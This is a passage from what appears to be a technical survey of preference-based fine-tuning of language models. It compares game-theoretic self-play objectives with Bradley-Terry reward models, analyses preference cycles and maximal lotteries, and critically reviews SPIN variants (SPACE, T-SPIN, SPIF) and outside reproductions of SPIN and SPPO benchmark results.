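With many answers, the result is far more dramatic. Liu and colleagues assume that people rank answers according to the Luce model, in which each answer has a positive weight $\lambda$. A labeller draws the top answer with probability proportional to the weights, then the next from those that remain, and so on. If at least three labellers rank $n$ answers in this way, and the weights stay within fixed bounds, then

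$$\Pr(\text{the majorities contain a cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive and do not depend on $n$. They conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences.

The assumption that labellers follow the Luce model weakens this conclusion. A labeller in that model ranks $y$ above $y'$ with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda')$, where $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ are the answers' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores $\log\lambda$, so the population's preferences have no cycles and a reward model can describe them exactly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel. If three answers have weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three labellers produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and a panel of a thousand almost never does. Adding more answers within the same bounds creates more near-ties, and a small panel will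 inevitably rank some of them in the wrong order.

The payoff in the preference game describes the whole population, not a panel, so the theorem gives no reason to choose the game over a reward model. The theorem does apply to developers who reduce several labels per pair to one majority vote before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent developers do this.

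### Telling cycles from noise

Researchers have counted cycles directly in the judgements of language models that act as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of triples of answers judged by GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples in which the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for cycles in the judgements of Llama 3 models on two public preference datasets, and treats them as a fault in the judge.

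Noise alone can produce rates like these. Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and three answers have adjacent scores one point apart. The win probabilities are 73%, 73% and 88%, and if the judge compares each pair once, the results form a cycle 12.7% of the time. A judge that flips a coin for every pair produces a cycle in a quarter of triples.

Repeated comparisons can separate the two explanations. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

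$$P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A) \;=\; P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C),$$

because the differences between scores cancel around the loop. Noise therefore produces cycles equally often in both directions, 6.4% each way in this example. In a true cycle with two-thirds majorities, 30% of triples would run one way and 4% the other.

Majority preferences can be transitive even when cycles in one direction are much more common than in the other. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. The majorities rank A over B over C, yet 21% of triples would form a cycle in one direction and 4% in the other. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that preferences that do not fit a set of scores split into a part that does fit and a cyclic part, and are intransitive only when the cyclic part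 dominates. In log-odds, adjacent scores in the example are 0.47 apart, and the cyclic part adds 0.53 to A's lead over B and to B's lead over C. It also reduces A's lead over C from 0.94 to 0.41, which is not enough to reverse it.

Cycles can also come from switching between consistent rankings, as Regenwetter and colleagues argued for people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes the same argument for language models, fitting a mixture of several rankings to a model's choices. According to the paper, the average can look stable while individual conversations differ, since each may draw on a different ranking.

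Preference models such as PairRM, the judge in SPPO's experiments, can also produce cycles because their output depends on the order of the two answers. Swapping the answers changes the estimated probability that one is preferred. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the output stays highly asymmetric even when training shuffles the order. The order can therefore determine which of two nearly tied answers gets the higher probability, and three such results can form a cycle that no person's preferences contain.

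All these counts concern language models. To measure cycles in people's judgements of chatbot answers, several people would have to compare all three pairs among the same three answers. But preference datasets usually contain one pair per prompt.

### Models built to represent cycles

An indirect test is to train a model that can represent cycles and see whether it predicts preferences better than a reward model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed the general preference model (GPM) for this purpose. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the smallest version, response $i$ gets a pair $(a_i, b_i)$, and the log-odds that it beats response $j$ are

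$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the two responses flips the sign, so the order in which they are presented cannot change which one is preferred. If $b$ is the same for every response, the formula reduces to a difference of scores and GPM becomes the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses have pairs spaced evenly around a circle, each response beats the next in a cycle. Longer lists built from several such pairs can represent any pattern of preferences. GPM processes each response once, so comparing eight responses takes eight passes through the network, while PairRM needs one for each of the 28 pairs.

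On cyclic preferences that the researchers constructed, GPM was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than chance. This confirms that GPM can learn cycles but doesn't show whether human preferences contain them. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score, GPM scored 82.29 and the Bradley-Terry model 74.85 when both started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B. When both started from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, with GPM at 91.90 and the Bradley-Terry model at 90.56.

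*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a GPM of any fixed size fails on some patterns in which one answer beats every member of a cycle. It proposes a hybrid that adds an ordinary score to GPM's cyclic term, and compares the three kinds of model on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the right answer from four. The table gives average accuracy for two sizes of GPM and of the hybrid.

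| Starting model | Bradley-Terry | GPM, small | GPM, large | Hybrid, small | Hybrid, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 55.32 | 56.40 | 57.63 | 57.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 69.69 | 70.95 | 70.67 |

GPM's advantage has disappeared, and the hybrid's is about a point. Huang and colleagues highlight the hybrid's lead in a category called Ties, where it scored 74.51 with Llama and the best of the other methods scored 73.53. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the lead appears to come from a single question. Removing one of the hybrid's constraints raised the larger Llama version's score from 70.67 to 71.25, which suggests that differences of this size don't mean much.

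Representing a cycle can't raise a model's score on either benchmark, because every question has answers marked as better or right. A higher score could instead come from a more flexible output layer. The hybrid's cyclic term isn't purely cyclic. Its vectors should in theory average to zero, but in a trained model based on Gemma they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). A non-zero average makes the term favour some responses against typical opponents, just as a score would. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may carry some of the transitive signal.

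They also used the preference models as judges for self-play. Gemma-2-9B started with a length-controlled win rate of 38.38% on AlpacaEval 2.0. SPPO raised this to 48.79% with a Bradley-Terry judge, and a modified version of SPPO raised it to 52.20% with the hybrid judge. The Bradley-Terry judge, which is an ordinary reward model, thus produced three quarters of the total gain. The modification also reduces the weight of the cyclic term, to 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the weight of the ordinary scores falls from 2 to 1.58. With a judge based on Gemma-2B, this schedule beat the hybrid with fixed weights by 1.75 points on AlpacaEval. If cycles were driving the improvement, ignoring them in the first of three rounds would be unlikely to help.

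### When the game changes nothing

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the unregularized equilibrium is a single answer exactly when one answer beats every other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward maximizer chooses the same answer. Cycles among the other answers don't affect the equilibrium. In one of their examples, three answers beat each other in a cycle by majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53%, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

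Without the fourth answer, the equilibrium mixes the other three, but the gain is tiny. The best single answer loses to its strongest rival 51% of the time, while the mixture loses to any answer at most 50% of the time. With majorities this small, a cycle in the preferences makes almost no practical difference.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) defends reward models on the grounds that they only need to rank responses correctly. But a fitted Bradley-Terry model can get the majority's ranking wrong even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank three answers $y_1, y_2, y_3$ from best to worst and three labellers rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. The answer $y_3$ beats each other answer by three votes to two, so the equilibrium always gives it. If the training data contain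 every comparison equally often, the Bradley-Terry model scores $y_1$ highest, because $y_1$ beats $y_2$ unanimously and loses to $y_3$ only narrowly.

Halpern and colleagues identify this ranking by average success as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method. It favours broadly acceptable answers, which critics say rewards blandness. The equilibrium follows majority preferences instead, and two of the five labellers rank its choice last, while nobody ranks $y_1$ last. So the game and the reward model can disagree without any cycle, and in this example the reward model's choice is better for the minority.

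### What the equilibrium guarantees

Voting theorists call the unregularized equilibrium a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends it as the target for fine-tuning. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. *Jackpot!* cites a 2020 proof that maximal lotteries are the only randomized rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions. In an experiment with invented cyclic preferences over three colours, a language model trained toward this target gave each colour about a third of the time.

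The equilibrium also never gives an answer from outside the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat everything outside it. Suppose three answers form a cycle and each beats a fourth. The Smith set is then the cycle, and the fourth answer gets no probability. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which payoffs preserve this property if one replaces the win probability $t$ with some function $\Psi(t)$. For functions continuous at ½, the answer is exactly those with

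$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

The log-odds, $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, satisfy both conditions, as do many stranger functions. The equilibrium therefore stays inside the Smith set even if a preference model misjudges the size of every majority, as long as the model picks the right winner of each pair and its probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including PairRM, do not guarantee that these probabilities add up to one. Averaging the estimates from both orders would fix this but take twice the computation.

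A different kind of guarantee concerns how much people like the answers, which comparisons don't reveal. Suppose each person privately scores every answer from 0 to 1, and chooses between two answers by applying the logistic function to $\kappa$ times the difference in scores, with $\kappa = 20$. If 60% of people score the first answer 0.1 and the second 0, while the other 40% score the first 0 and the second 1, the first wins 53% of comparisons. The equilibrium policy therefore always gives the first answer, as does a reward maximizer, although the second has an average score nearly seven times as high.

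Halpern and colleagues report bounds on this loss. For large $\kappa$, the best answer can be worth at most about $\kappa/2$ times as much as the equilibrium, and no rule that learns from one comparison per person can guarantee better. For reward maximization without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\kappa$ and at most of order $\kappa^2$. A matching result holds with the penalty if the equilibrium is compared only with policies no further from the reference. These bounds are the strongest theoretical argument for the equilibrium that doesn't rely on cycles, but they describe only the worst case, and at $\kappa = 20$ they guarantee only that the equilibrium's loss is at most roughly tenfold. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under some conditions, reveal enough to do better.

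The equilibrium is less robust to near-copies than to exact copies. If someone rewords an answer and a tiny majority prefers the new wording, and nothing else changes, all of the original's probability moves to the reworded version. A reader may not notice the switch, but it shows how sharply the unregularized solution reacts to small differences.

### The 51% majority

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Both the equilibrium policy and a reward maximizer give the first answer every time. Shi and colleagues contrast this with preference matching, which would give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. More generally, under the Bradley-Terry model, preference matching gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also rejects both the equilibrium and reward maximization, and proposes a policy that reflects the proportion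 of the population holding each preference.

Shi and colleagues prove that a payoff can't guarantee that the only equilibrium is a policy matching the target probabilities if it depends smoothly on the ratio between two answers' target probabilities, gives the same value whenever an answer is compared with itself, and doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. Payoffs that use the number of possible answers can guarantee this, but for a language model that number is extremely large and unknown.

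The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which can bring the equilibrium close to matching. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy. At $\tau = 0.2$, majorities of 51%, 70% and 90% get their preferred answer 51%, 73% and 88% of the time, respectively, under the regularized equilibrium. At $\tau = 0.01$, close to the value Munos and colleagues used, a 51% majority gets its answer 73% of the time, and a 70% majority practically always. How often the model gives the minority's answer thus depends mostly on the strength of the penalty, which researchers usually tune for win rates.

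### One good answer or a lottery

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants one good answer, and it isn't obvious why they should care that the system picked it at random. In the cycle of three equal groups with consistent rankings, every answer is the favourite of a third of people and the last choice of another third. A model that always gives A and a model that picks at random therefore produce the same average satisfaction. Picking at random only ensures that no group always gets its last choice.

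Choosing answers by lottery does harm on factual questions. If judges' votes on three conflicting answers form a cycle, at most one of the answers is right, and a model that follows the equilibrium will keep giving the wrong ones. Koriyama and Liang raise a related objection, that playing the game trains a model against a worst-case opponent and is "intrinsically more pessimistic" than maximizing a reward. There is no such opponent when a person reads an answer, although a rival company's model that beats yours in most comparisons comes close.

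One reply is that fairness over many conversations matters, particularly for questions of taste or politics, where always giving the same answer would impose one view on millions of people. This is reasonable, but the argument is strongest when opinion is evenly divided, and the equilibrium protects minorities only when preferences form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the equilibrium always gives that answer, even if the other 49% would all prefer a different one.

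Cai and Zheng (2026) make the same criticism in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, but propose showing the user $k$ answers and letting them choose. With the 51% majority, the equilibrium produces $k$ copies of the same answer, so the chance that a user finds their favourite stays at 51% however many answers they see. If a policy gives each of the two answers half the time, that chance is 50% with one answer, 75% with two and 94% with four. They prove that a suitable policy, sampled $k$ times, satisfies a user at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any model that gives one answer, and that no method can guarantee more. In some cases, the equilibrium of the ordinary game guarantees only about ½ for every $k$.

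The better policy is also an equilibrium, but of a game with $k+1$ players, in which a player scores when a user prefers its answer to all the others. A player does better by answering differently from the rest, because a copy of a rival's answer adds little. Cai and Zheng prove convergence guarantees for self-play in this game. Self-play can therefore serve a divided population without relying on cycles in preferences, if the payoff directly rewards variety.

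Developers can also try to find out what each user wants. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several reward models for different groups, or estimate an individual's preferences from a few choices. If such a method succeeds, most of the disagreement that produces group cycles disappears, since each person's own preferences are usually close to a consistent ranking. But there is a risk that people will then mostly hear what they already think.

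## From late 2025: Repairs to SPIN

SPIN trains a model to tell demonstrations from its own answers, using the DPO loss and always labelling the demonstration as the winner. Between late 2025 and early 2026, two groups published three replacements for that loss. A group at Nanjing University and Alibaba proposed one in *SPACE* and another, T-SPIN, in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. Li and colleagues, at the University of North Carolina and Microsoft, proposed the third, SPIF, and proved that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning.

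### The faults

For one prompt, let $a$ be the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ of the demonstration and $b$ the log ratio of the model's own sample. SPIN's loss for the pair is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\lambda(a-b)}\big),$$

which depends only on the gap $a-b$. The Nanjing group points out that if the sample is the same text as the demonstration, the gap is zero whatever the parameters are. The loss is then constant, so every model is optimal and training has nothing to steer it. They blame this for runs in which SPIN's scores peaked and then fell.

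The objection holds for identical texts but not for identical distributions. A model that had learned the data distribution perfectly would still almost never write the same essay as the demonstration, and the logistic loss isn't constant for two different texts. By the symmetry argument behind Chen and colleagues' theorem, its average is lowest when $a=b$ for every pair, which means leaving the model unchanged. The objection holds for a loss that is linear in the gap, because the averages over demonstrations and samples then cancel for any parameters. They also cancel in *SPACE*'s formula for SPIN's objective, which subtracts one loss from another instead of applying the loss to the gap.

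Two weaker objections still hold. First, as the model approaches the data, the average difference between demonstrations and samples shrinks, but the incidental differences within each pair don't, so the model increasingly fits those in later rounds. Second, SPIN's loss, like other pairwise losses, can widen the gap between preferred and rejected text while making the preferred text less likely. The Nanjing group saw this in SPIN's first round, when the log ratios of both demonstrations and samples fell.

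Li and colleagues object that nothing limits the implicit reward $\lambda a$. In their runs, the size of SPIN's gradient fell from about 10,000 to about 0.0001. This fits the logistic loss, which flattens once the gap is large. They also object that SPIN labels the demonstration as better even when it isn't, which is true of all three repairs too.

### SPACE: scoring each text separately

SPACE borrows noise-contrastive estimation, a 2010 method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from noise. The noise here is the model's own samples. Suppose a pool holds $\mu$ samples for every demonstration. A text $y$ drawn from the pool is a demonstration with probability $\pi_{\text{data}}(y)/(\pi_{\text{data}}(y)+\mu\,\pi_t(y))$. SPACE builds its classifier by putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi_{\text{data}}$. With $\mu=1$, the setting in the main experiments,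 the loss for a demonstration and a sample is

$$\log(1+e^{-a}) + \log(1+e^{b}).$$

SPACE's loss has separate terms for the demonstration and the sample. At $a=½$, $b=-½$ the loss is 0.95, and at $a=-2$, $b=-3$ it is 2.18, while SPIN's loss, like DPO's, is the same at both points. If the two texts are identical, SPACE's loss is lowest at $a=0$, so training pulls that text back to its previous probability. At the start of each round, however, both log ratios are zero and SPACE's gradient points in the same direction as SPIN's, so the two methods differ only once the model changes.

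The Nanjing group proves that the loss has its minimum at $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{data}}$ and that a model already there stays there. They present the second result as an advantage over SPIN, but SPIN's logistic loss has the same property, and an exact round of SPIN with $\lambda=1$ also reaches the data distribution. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) had already used the idea for image models, building the discriminator of a generative adversarial network from the image model's own likelihood ratio.

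Five rounds of training on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations raised Mistral-7B's average over ten benchmarks from 48.42 to 52.43. The supervised checkpoint that SPIN had started from rose from 44.88 to 49.00. About half of Mistral's gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Two rounds on the 50,000 demonstrations also beat supervised training on 200,000.

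In one of the group's side experiments, sampling more answers from the original model produced most of the second round's gain without an improved opponent. With one sample per demonstration, the average was 50.18 after the first round and 51.48 after the second. With three samples per demonstration, all from the original model, the first round alone reached 51.25. That single round took 11.3 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with about 8 hours for two ordinary rounds.

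### T-SPIN: adding the first model's answers

T-SPIN adds a third text to each pair, the answer $y_0$ that the starting model gave before any self-play. It also drops the reference policy. The opponent in T-SPIN maximizes its score plus $\alpha$ times its entropy, with no penalty for leaving $\pi_t$, so the score that makes one network enough is $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$. With $y$ the demonstration and $y'$ the current sample, the loss is

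$$\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y') - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big).$$

The second term rewards the model for ranking its recent answers above its earliest ones. It is meant to keep training stable when demonstrations and samples become hard to tell apart. This ranking is another automatic label, and it will be wrong on some prompts because the recent answer will be worse than the earliest one.

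The reference is dropped because SPIN trains on a ratio of probabilities, whereas a model generates text according to the probabilities themselves. In SPIN's second round, nearly half of the texts that the Nanjing group examined had the higher reward but the lower likelihood. That isn't a fault in itself, because a demonstration can become a hundred times more likely, as it should, and still be less likely than a bland answer.

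The reference also turns out to do useful work. The paper proves the form of the opponent's best reply and of the gradient, but not that training leads to the data distribution, and in general it doesn't. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the calculation that gave SPIN's exact update gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}.$$

In the earlier example, demonstrations use the first of two responses 80% of the time and the model starts at 50%. If each round reaches its exact minimum, the model alternates between 80% and 50% forever. The triplet damps these swings. With the group's settings, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ from the second round on, the model goes to 80%, 54%, 75%, 59%, and 72%, and eventually settles at 67% instead of the demonstrations' 80%. Real training stops well short of each exact minimum, so this example doesn't predict what happens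 to a 7-billion-parameter model.

On a different set of ten benchmarks, T-SPIN raised the supervised checkpoint's score from 38.56 to 43.47 in five rounds with 50,000 demonstrations. Removing the second term lowered the final score to 41.79. Nearly 90% of the gain came from GSM8K and IFEval. The checkpoint started at 2.76% on IFEval, although the base Mistral-7B scored 23.63%. The prompt format probably didn't suit the checkpoint, in which case part of the rise to 31.08% recovered an ability the base model already had.

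### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation learning comes from work on control and robotics. One player looks for a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner then tries to earn that reward. Li and colleagues put self-play in this form:

$$\max_r\,\min_\pi\; g\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)-\psi(r).$$

The link function $g$ and the regularizer $\psi$ determine which distance between the two distributions the learner minimizes.

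Suppose $g$ is linear and $\psi$ only restricts rewards to between $-R$ and $R$. The best reward is then $R$ for every response that is more common in the data than in the model's output, and $-R$ for every other response. In the 80%-against-50% example, the difference in average reward is $0.6R$. In general it is $2R$ times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

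If $\psi$ instead charges $\tfrac{c}{2}$ times the average squared reward under each distribution, the best reward is

$$r(y)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)-\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)+\pi(y)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In the example it is $0.23/c$ for the first response and $-0.43/c$ for the second. The learner then minimizes a χ² divergence, an average of squared relative differences, between the data and an equal mixture of data and model. SPIN's ideal score, $\log(\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$, has no such limit.

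| Algorithm | Link | Regularizer | Distance | Imitates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Logistic | Cap on the reward, arbitrarily large | KL | Demonstrations |
| SPIN with a linear loss | Linear | Cap on the reward, arbitrarily large | Total variation | Demonstrations |
| SPIF | Linear | Average squared reward | Mixed χ² | Demonstrations |
| Iterated DPO | Logistic | Cap on the reward, arbitrarily large | KL | A judge's choices |
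| SPPO, INPO | Linear | Average squared reward | Mixed χ² | A judge's choices |

INPO also has a KL penalty toward the reference policy. The KL entry for SPIN relies on a proof that exact rounds with $\lambda\ge1$ shrink the KL divergence from the data, so the entry doesn't cover the $\lambda=0.1$ that Chen and colleagues used.

To fit SPPO into the scheme, Li and colleagues count each sampled response as partly the expert's, weighted by its win rate, and partly the learner's, weighted by one minus the win rate. The best reward is then proportional to the win rate minus ½, which gives SPPO's loss.

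Their extension to iterated DPO contains a mistake. They claim that each round brings the policy closer to one proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, on the grounds that this policy has the highest average reward. But always giving the top-scoring answer does better. For two answers with scores of 1 and 0, equal starting probabilities and a penalty weight of 1, the first round raises the better answer's probability to the supposed target of 73%, and the next two raise it to 88% and 95%.

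Li and colleagues also bound the duality gap, here the most the reward player could gain against the average policy plus the most the policy player could gain against the average reward. After $K$ rounds it is at most of order

$$\frac{(D+B)\,R^2}{\sqrt K},$$

where $R$ is the cap on the reward, $D$ is the largest KL divergence from the data to any allowed policy, and $B$ is a constant that comes from penalizing changes in the reward between rounds. The proof needs a linear link, exact updates for both players, and model classes that contain the right answers. It therefore doesn't cover SPIN's logistic loss. Nor does it cover the final model, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

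They take the $R^2$ as a reason to prefer a bounded reward, but rewards have no natural unit, so halving every reward halves the gap without changing any policy. In the proof, the policy player's share of the bound is $(\tfrac12DR^2+1)/\sqrt K$, and its second term doesn't shrink with $R$. If the step sizes scale with $R$, the whole bound becomes proportional to $R$, and what it implies about the distance between policy and data no longer depends on $R$.

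### SPIF: fixed targets

Substituting $r=\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ into the χ² version of the game turns it into a least-squares problem. For one demonstration and one sample, SPIF's loss is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\lambda a-\frac1c\Big)^2+\tfrac12\Big(\lambda b+\frac1c\Big)^2,$$

plus $\zeta/2$ times the average of $a^2$ and $b^2$, which discourages large changes within a round. If a text appears both as demonstration and as sample, the two targets cancel and its probability stays where it was.

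Li and colleagues set $\lambda=0.001$ and $c=2$, which caps the reward at ½, but a reward of ½ means a log ratio of 500. SPPO with $\eta=1000$ sets the same targets, 500 for a response certain to win and −500 for one certain to lose, so SPIF amounts to SPPO with the demonstration as guaranteed winner. SPIF's rewards were much smaller than SPIN's, but the small $\lambda$ complicates that comparison. SPIN's usual multiplier is 0.1, so its rewards would be a hundred times larger even if both models had changed equally.

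The extra term matters more than the cap. At the published value of $\zeta=0.001$, it outweighs the $\lambda^2a^2$ part of the loss several hundredfold and lowers the target for $a$ from 500 to about 1 or less. Yet removing it lowered the HellaSwag score by only 1.9 points and the scores on three other tests by less than half a point each. Short training at a low learning rate probably limited the updates more than the loss did, as in SPIN and SPPO.

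### Why not just supervised training?

According to the imitation account, SPIN learns to match the distribution of its demonstrations and does not learn preferences, so the demonstrations limit how well the model can perform. Li and colleagues ran six rounds of SPIF on Qwen3-4B and found that scores leveled off after the third, which they consider consistent with such a limit.

The account doesn't explain why SPIN should do better than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, which directly minimizes the same KL divergence. The repaired methods nevertheless outperformed supervised fine-tuning. The scores below are averages over each paper's benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

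| Method and model | Start | Supervised training | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B checkpoint | 38.56 | 42.01 (200,000 demonstrations) | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN, Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 44.17 (200,000) | 45.02 |
| SPIF, Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 (50,000) | 66.67 |
| SPIF, Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 (50,000) | 65.53 |
| SPIF, Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 (50,000) | 74.02 |

Self-play used 50,000 demonstrations in every row. Li and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, so their leads of 0.7 to 1.8 points are more believable than if they came from a single run. The lead was smallest for Qwen3-14B, the strongest model, which probably had the least to learn from demonstrations written by GPT-3.5. When both methods used 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN scored 39.75 after one round, behind supervised training at 40.65, but reached 42.56 after two rounds.

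One explanation comes from robotics. A robot that only copies an expert's moves can drift into situations the expert never met, where its errors compound, and practising with its own behaviour helps it recover. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes recent theory that weakens the analogy. A policy that exactly minimizes the supervised loss has a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the task gets longer, and text generation is simpler than robotics because the model's own tokens fully determine what comes next. Neural networks can't be relied on to reach the exact minimum, though, and the tutorial reports no known study of how the remaining error affects performance.

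The choice of distance offers another possible explanation. When a model can't match the data exactly, supervised training makes it spread its probability over everything in the demonstrations, including what it does badly. Some other distances favour doing part of the data well. The mixed χ² divergence has an upper limit, so no single missing answer can dominate it, whereas the supervised loss grows without limit as an answer becomes less likely. This could explain a gain for SPIF, but not for SPIN, which has the same distance in the table as supervised training.

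The Nanjing group's measurements suggest that SPIN's gains don't come from the model getting closer to the data. The KL divergence from the data falls only if the demonstrations become more likely on average, and in SPIN's first round they became less likely. By the measure used in the imitation account, the model therefore moved away from its target. Measuring the likelihood of held-out demonstrations after each round, along with the benchmark scores, would show whether the two ever improve together.

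## 2024 to 2026: What tests by others found

Most of the scores so far come from each method's inventors, who chose the benchmarks, tuned their own method most carefully and decided which runs to publish. Since 2024, other researchers have tested some of the same methods, and how much weight their results deserve depends on why they ran the tests.

Most outside tests come from rival researchers who use an older method as the baseline for a new one. They are biased against the older method, because they have little reason to search carefully for its best learning rate. Some copy the published scores instead of rerunning the method, which adds no evidence. A team that independently reproduces a method has no new method to promote, but it puts most of its effort into the one it set out to study, so it may run the baselines poorly. Anyone can also test a model that the inventors have released.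 This removes the doubt about tuning, but the inventors still chose which model to release, and the test usually relies on the same kind of judge.

### SPIN against its successors

The Nanjing group reran SPIN as a baseline for *SPACE*, and Li and colleagues reran it for SPIF. The scores below are averages over each group's own tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Run by | Starting model | Tests | Start | Supervised training | SPIN, best round | SPIN, last round |
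|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN's inventors | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 6 | 58.14 | 57.23 | 63.16 | 63.16 |
| *SPACE* | Mistral-7B | 10 | 48.42 | – | 49.33 | 48.57 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 64.78 |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.47 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 4 | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.44 | 73.35 |

The choice of tests explains much of the drop in SPIN's gain, from 5 points in the original to at most 1.5 in the reruns. Li and colleagues' main comparison uses ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande, four of the original six tests. On those four, the original gain after four rounds was only 1.7 points, close to the 1.5 and 1.3 that Li and colleagues found for the two smaller models. The rest of the original gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

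*SPACE* includes both of those tests, and SPIN did less well on them than in the original. By the third round, SPIN had raised Mistral-7B's TruthfulQA score from 42.6 to 46.9, a gain of 4.3 points compared with 11 in the original run. On GSM8K, the original run rose from 26.8 to 39.0, but it started from a copy of Mistral-7B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The plain Mistral-7B in *SPACE* starts at 37.7. This suggests that much of SPIN's twelve-point gain in maths recovered what the model had lost during supervised fine-tuning, though the comparison is rough because different versions of the evaluation software give different scores.

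The Nanjing group treats SPIN's decline after the third round as a sign of instability. Nearly three quarters of that decline comes from GSM8K, a test of school maths, where SPIN scored 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7 over the five rounds. SPIN averaged 50.3 on the other nine tests in the third round and 50.1 in the fifth, so its performance levelled off outside school maths.

Li and colleagues' five-seed comparison with supervised training on the same demonstrations is more damaging to SPIN. After three rounds, SPIN scored 0.1 points lower than supervised training with Qwen3-4B, and 0.2 and 0.1 points higher with the other two models. SPIN's inventors had found that more supervised training didn't help, but their model had already trained on those demonstrations. Li and colleagues' models presumably hadn't, and for such models supervised training seems to do about as well as three rounds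 of SPIN, without any sampling. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so SPIN might do somewhat better with more careful tuning.

### SPPO: copied scores and few reruns

SPPO appears as a baseline in many later papers, but few of the numbers they report for it are new. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, except in the last row.

| Reported by | Starting model | Start | SPPO | Where the SPPO score comes from |
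|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 17.11 | 28.53 | Original run |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 17.11 | 28.53 | Copied |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 18.84 | 34.90 | Released model, judged by GPT-4 Turbo |
| *RSPO* | Mistral-7B | 17.11 | 28.53 | Copied |
| *RSPO* | Mistral-7B | 17.11 | 29.17 | Retrained, best of nine rounds |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 22.92 | 38.77 | Original run |
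| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 22.92 | 38.77 | Copied |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 28.31 | 44.79 | Released model, judged by GPT-4 Turbo |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.71 | 31.28 | Retrained for 3 epochs, different opponent and judge |

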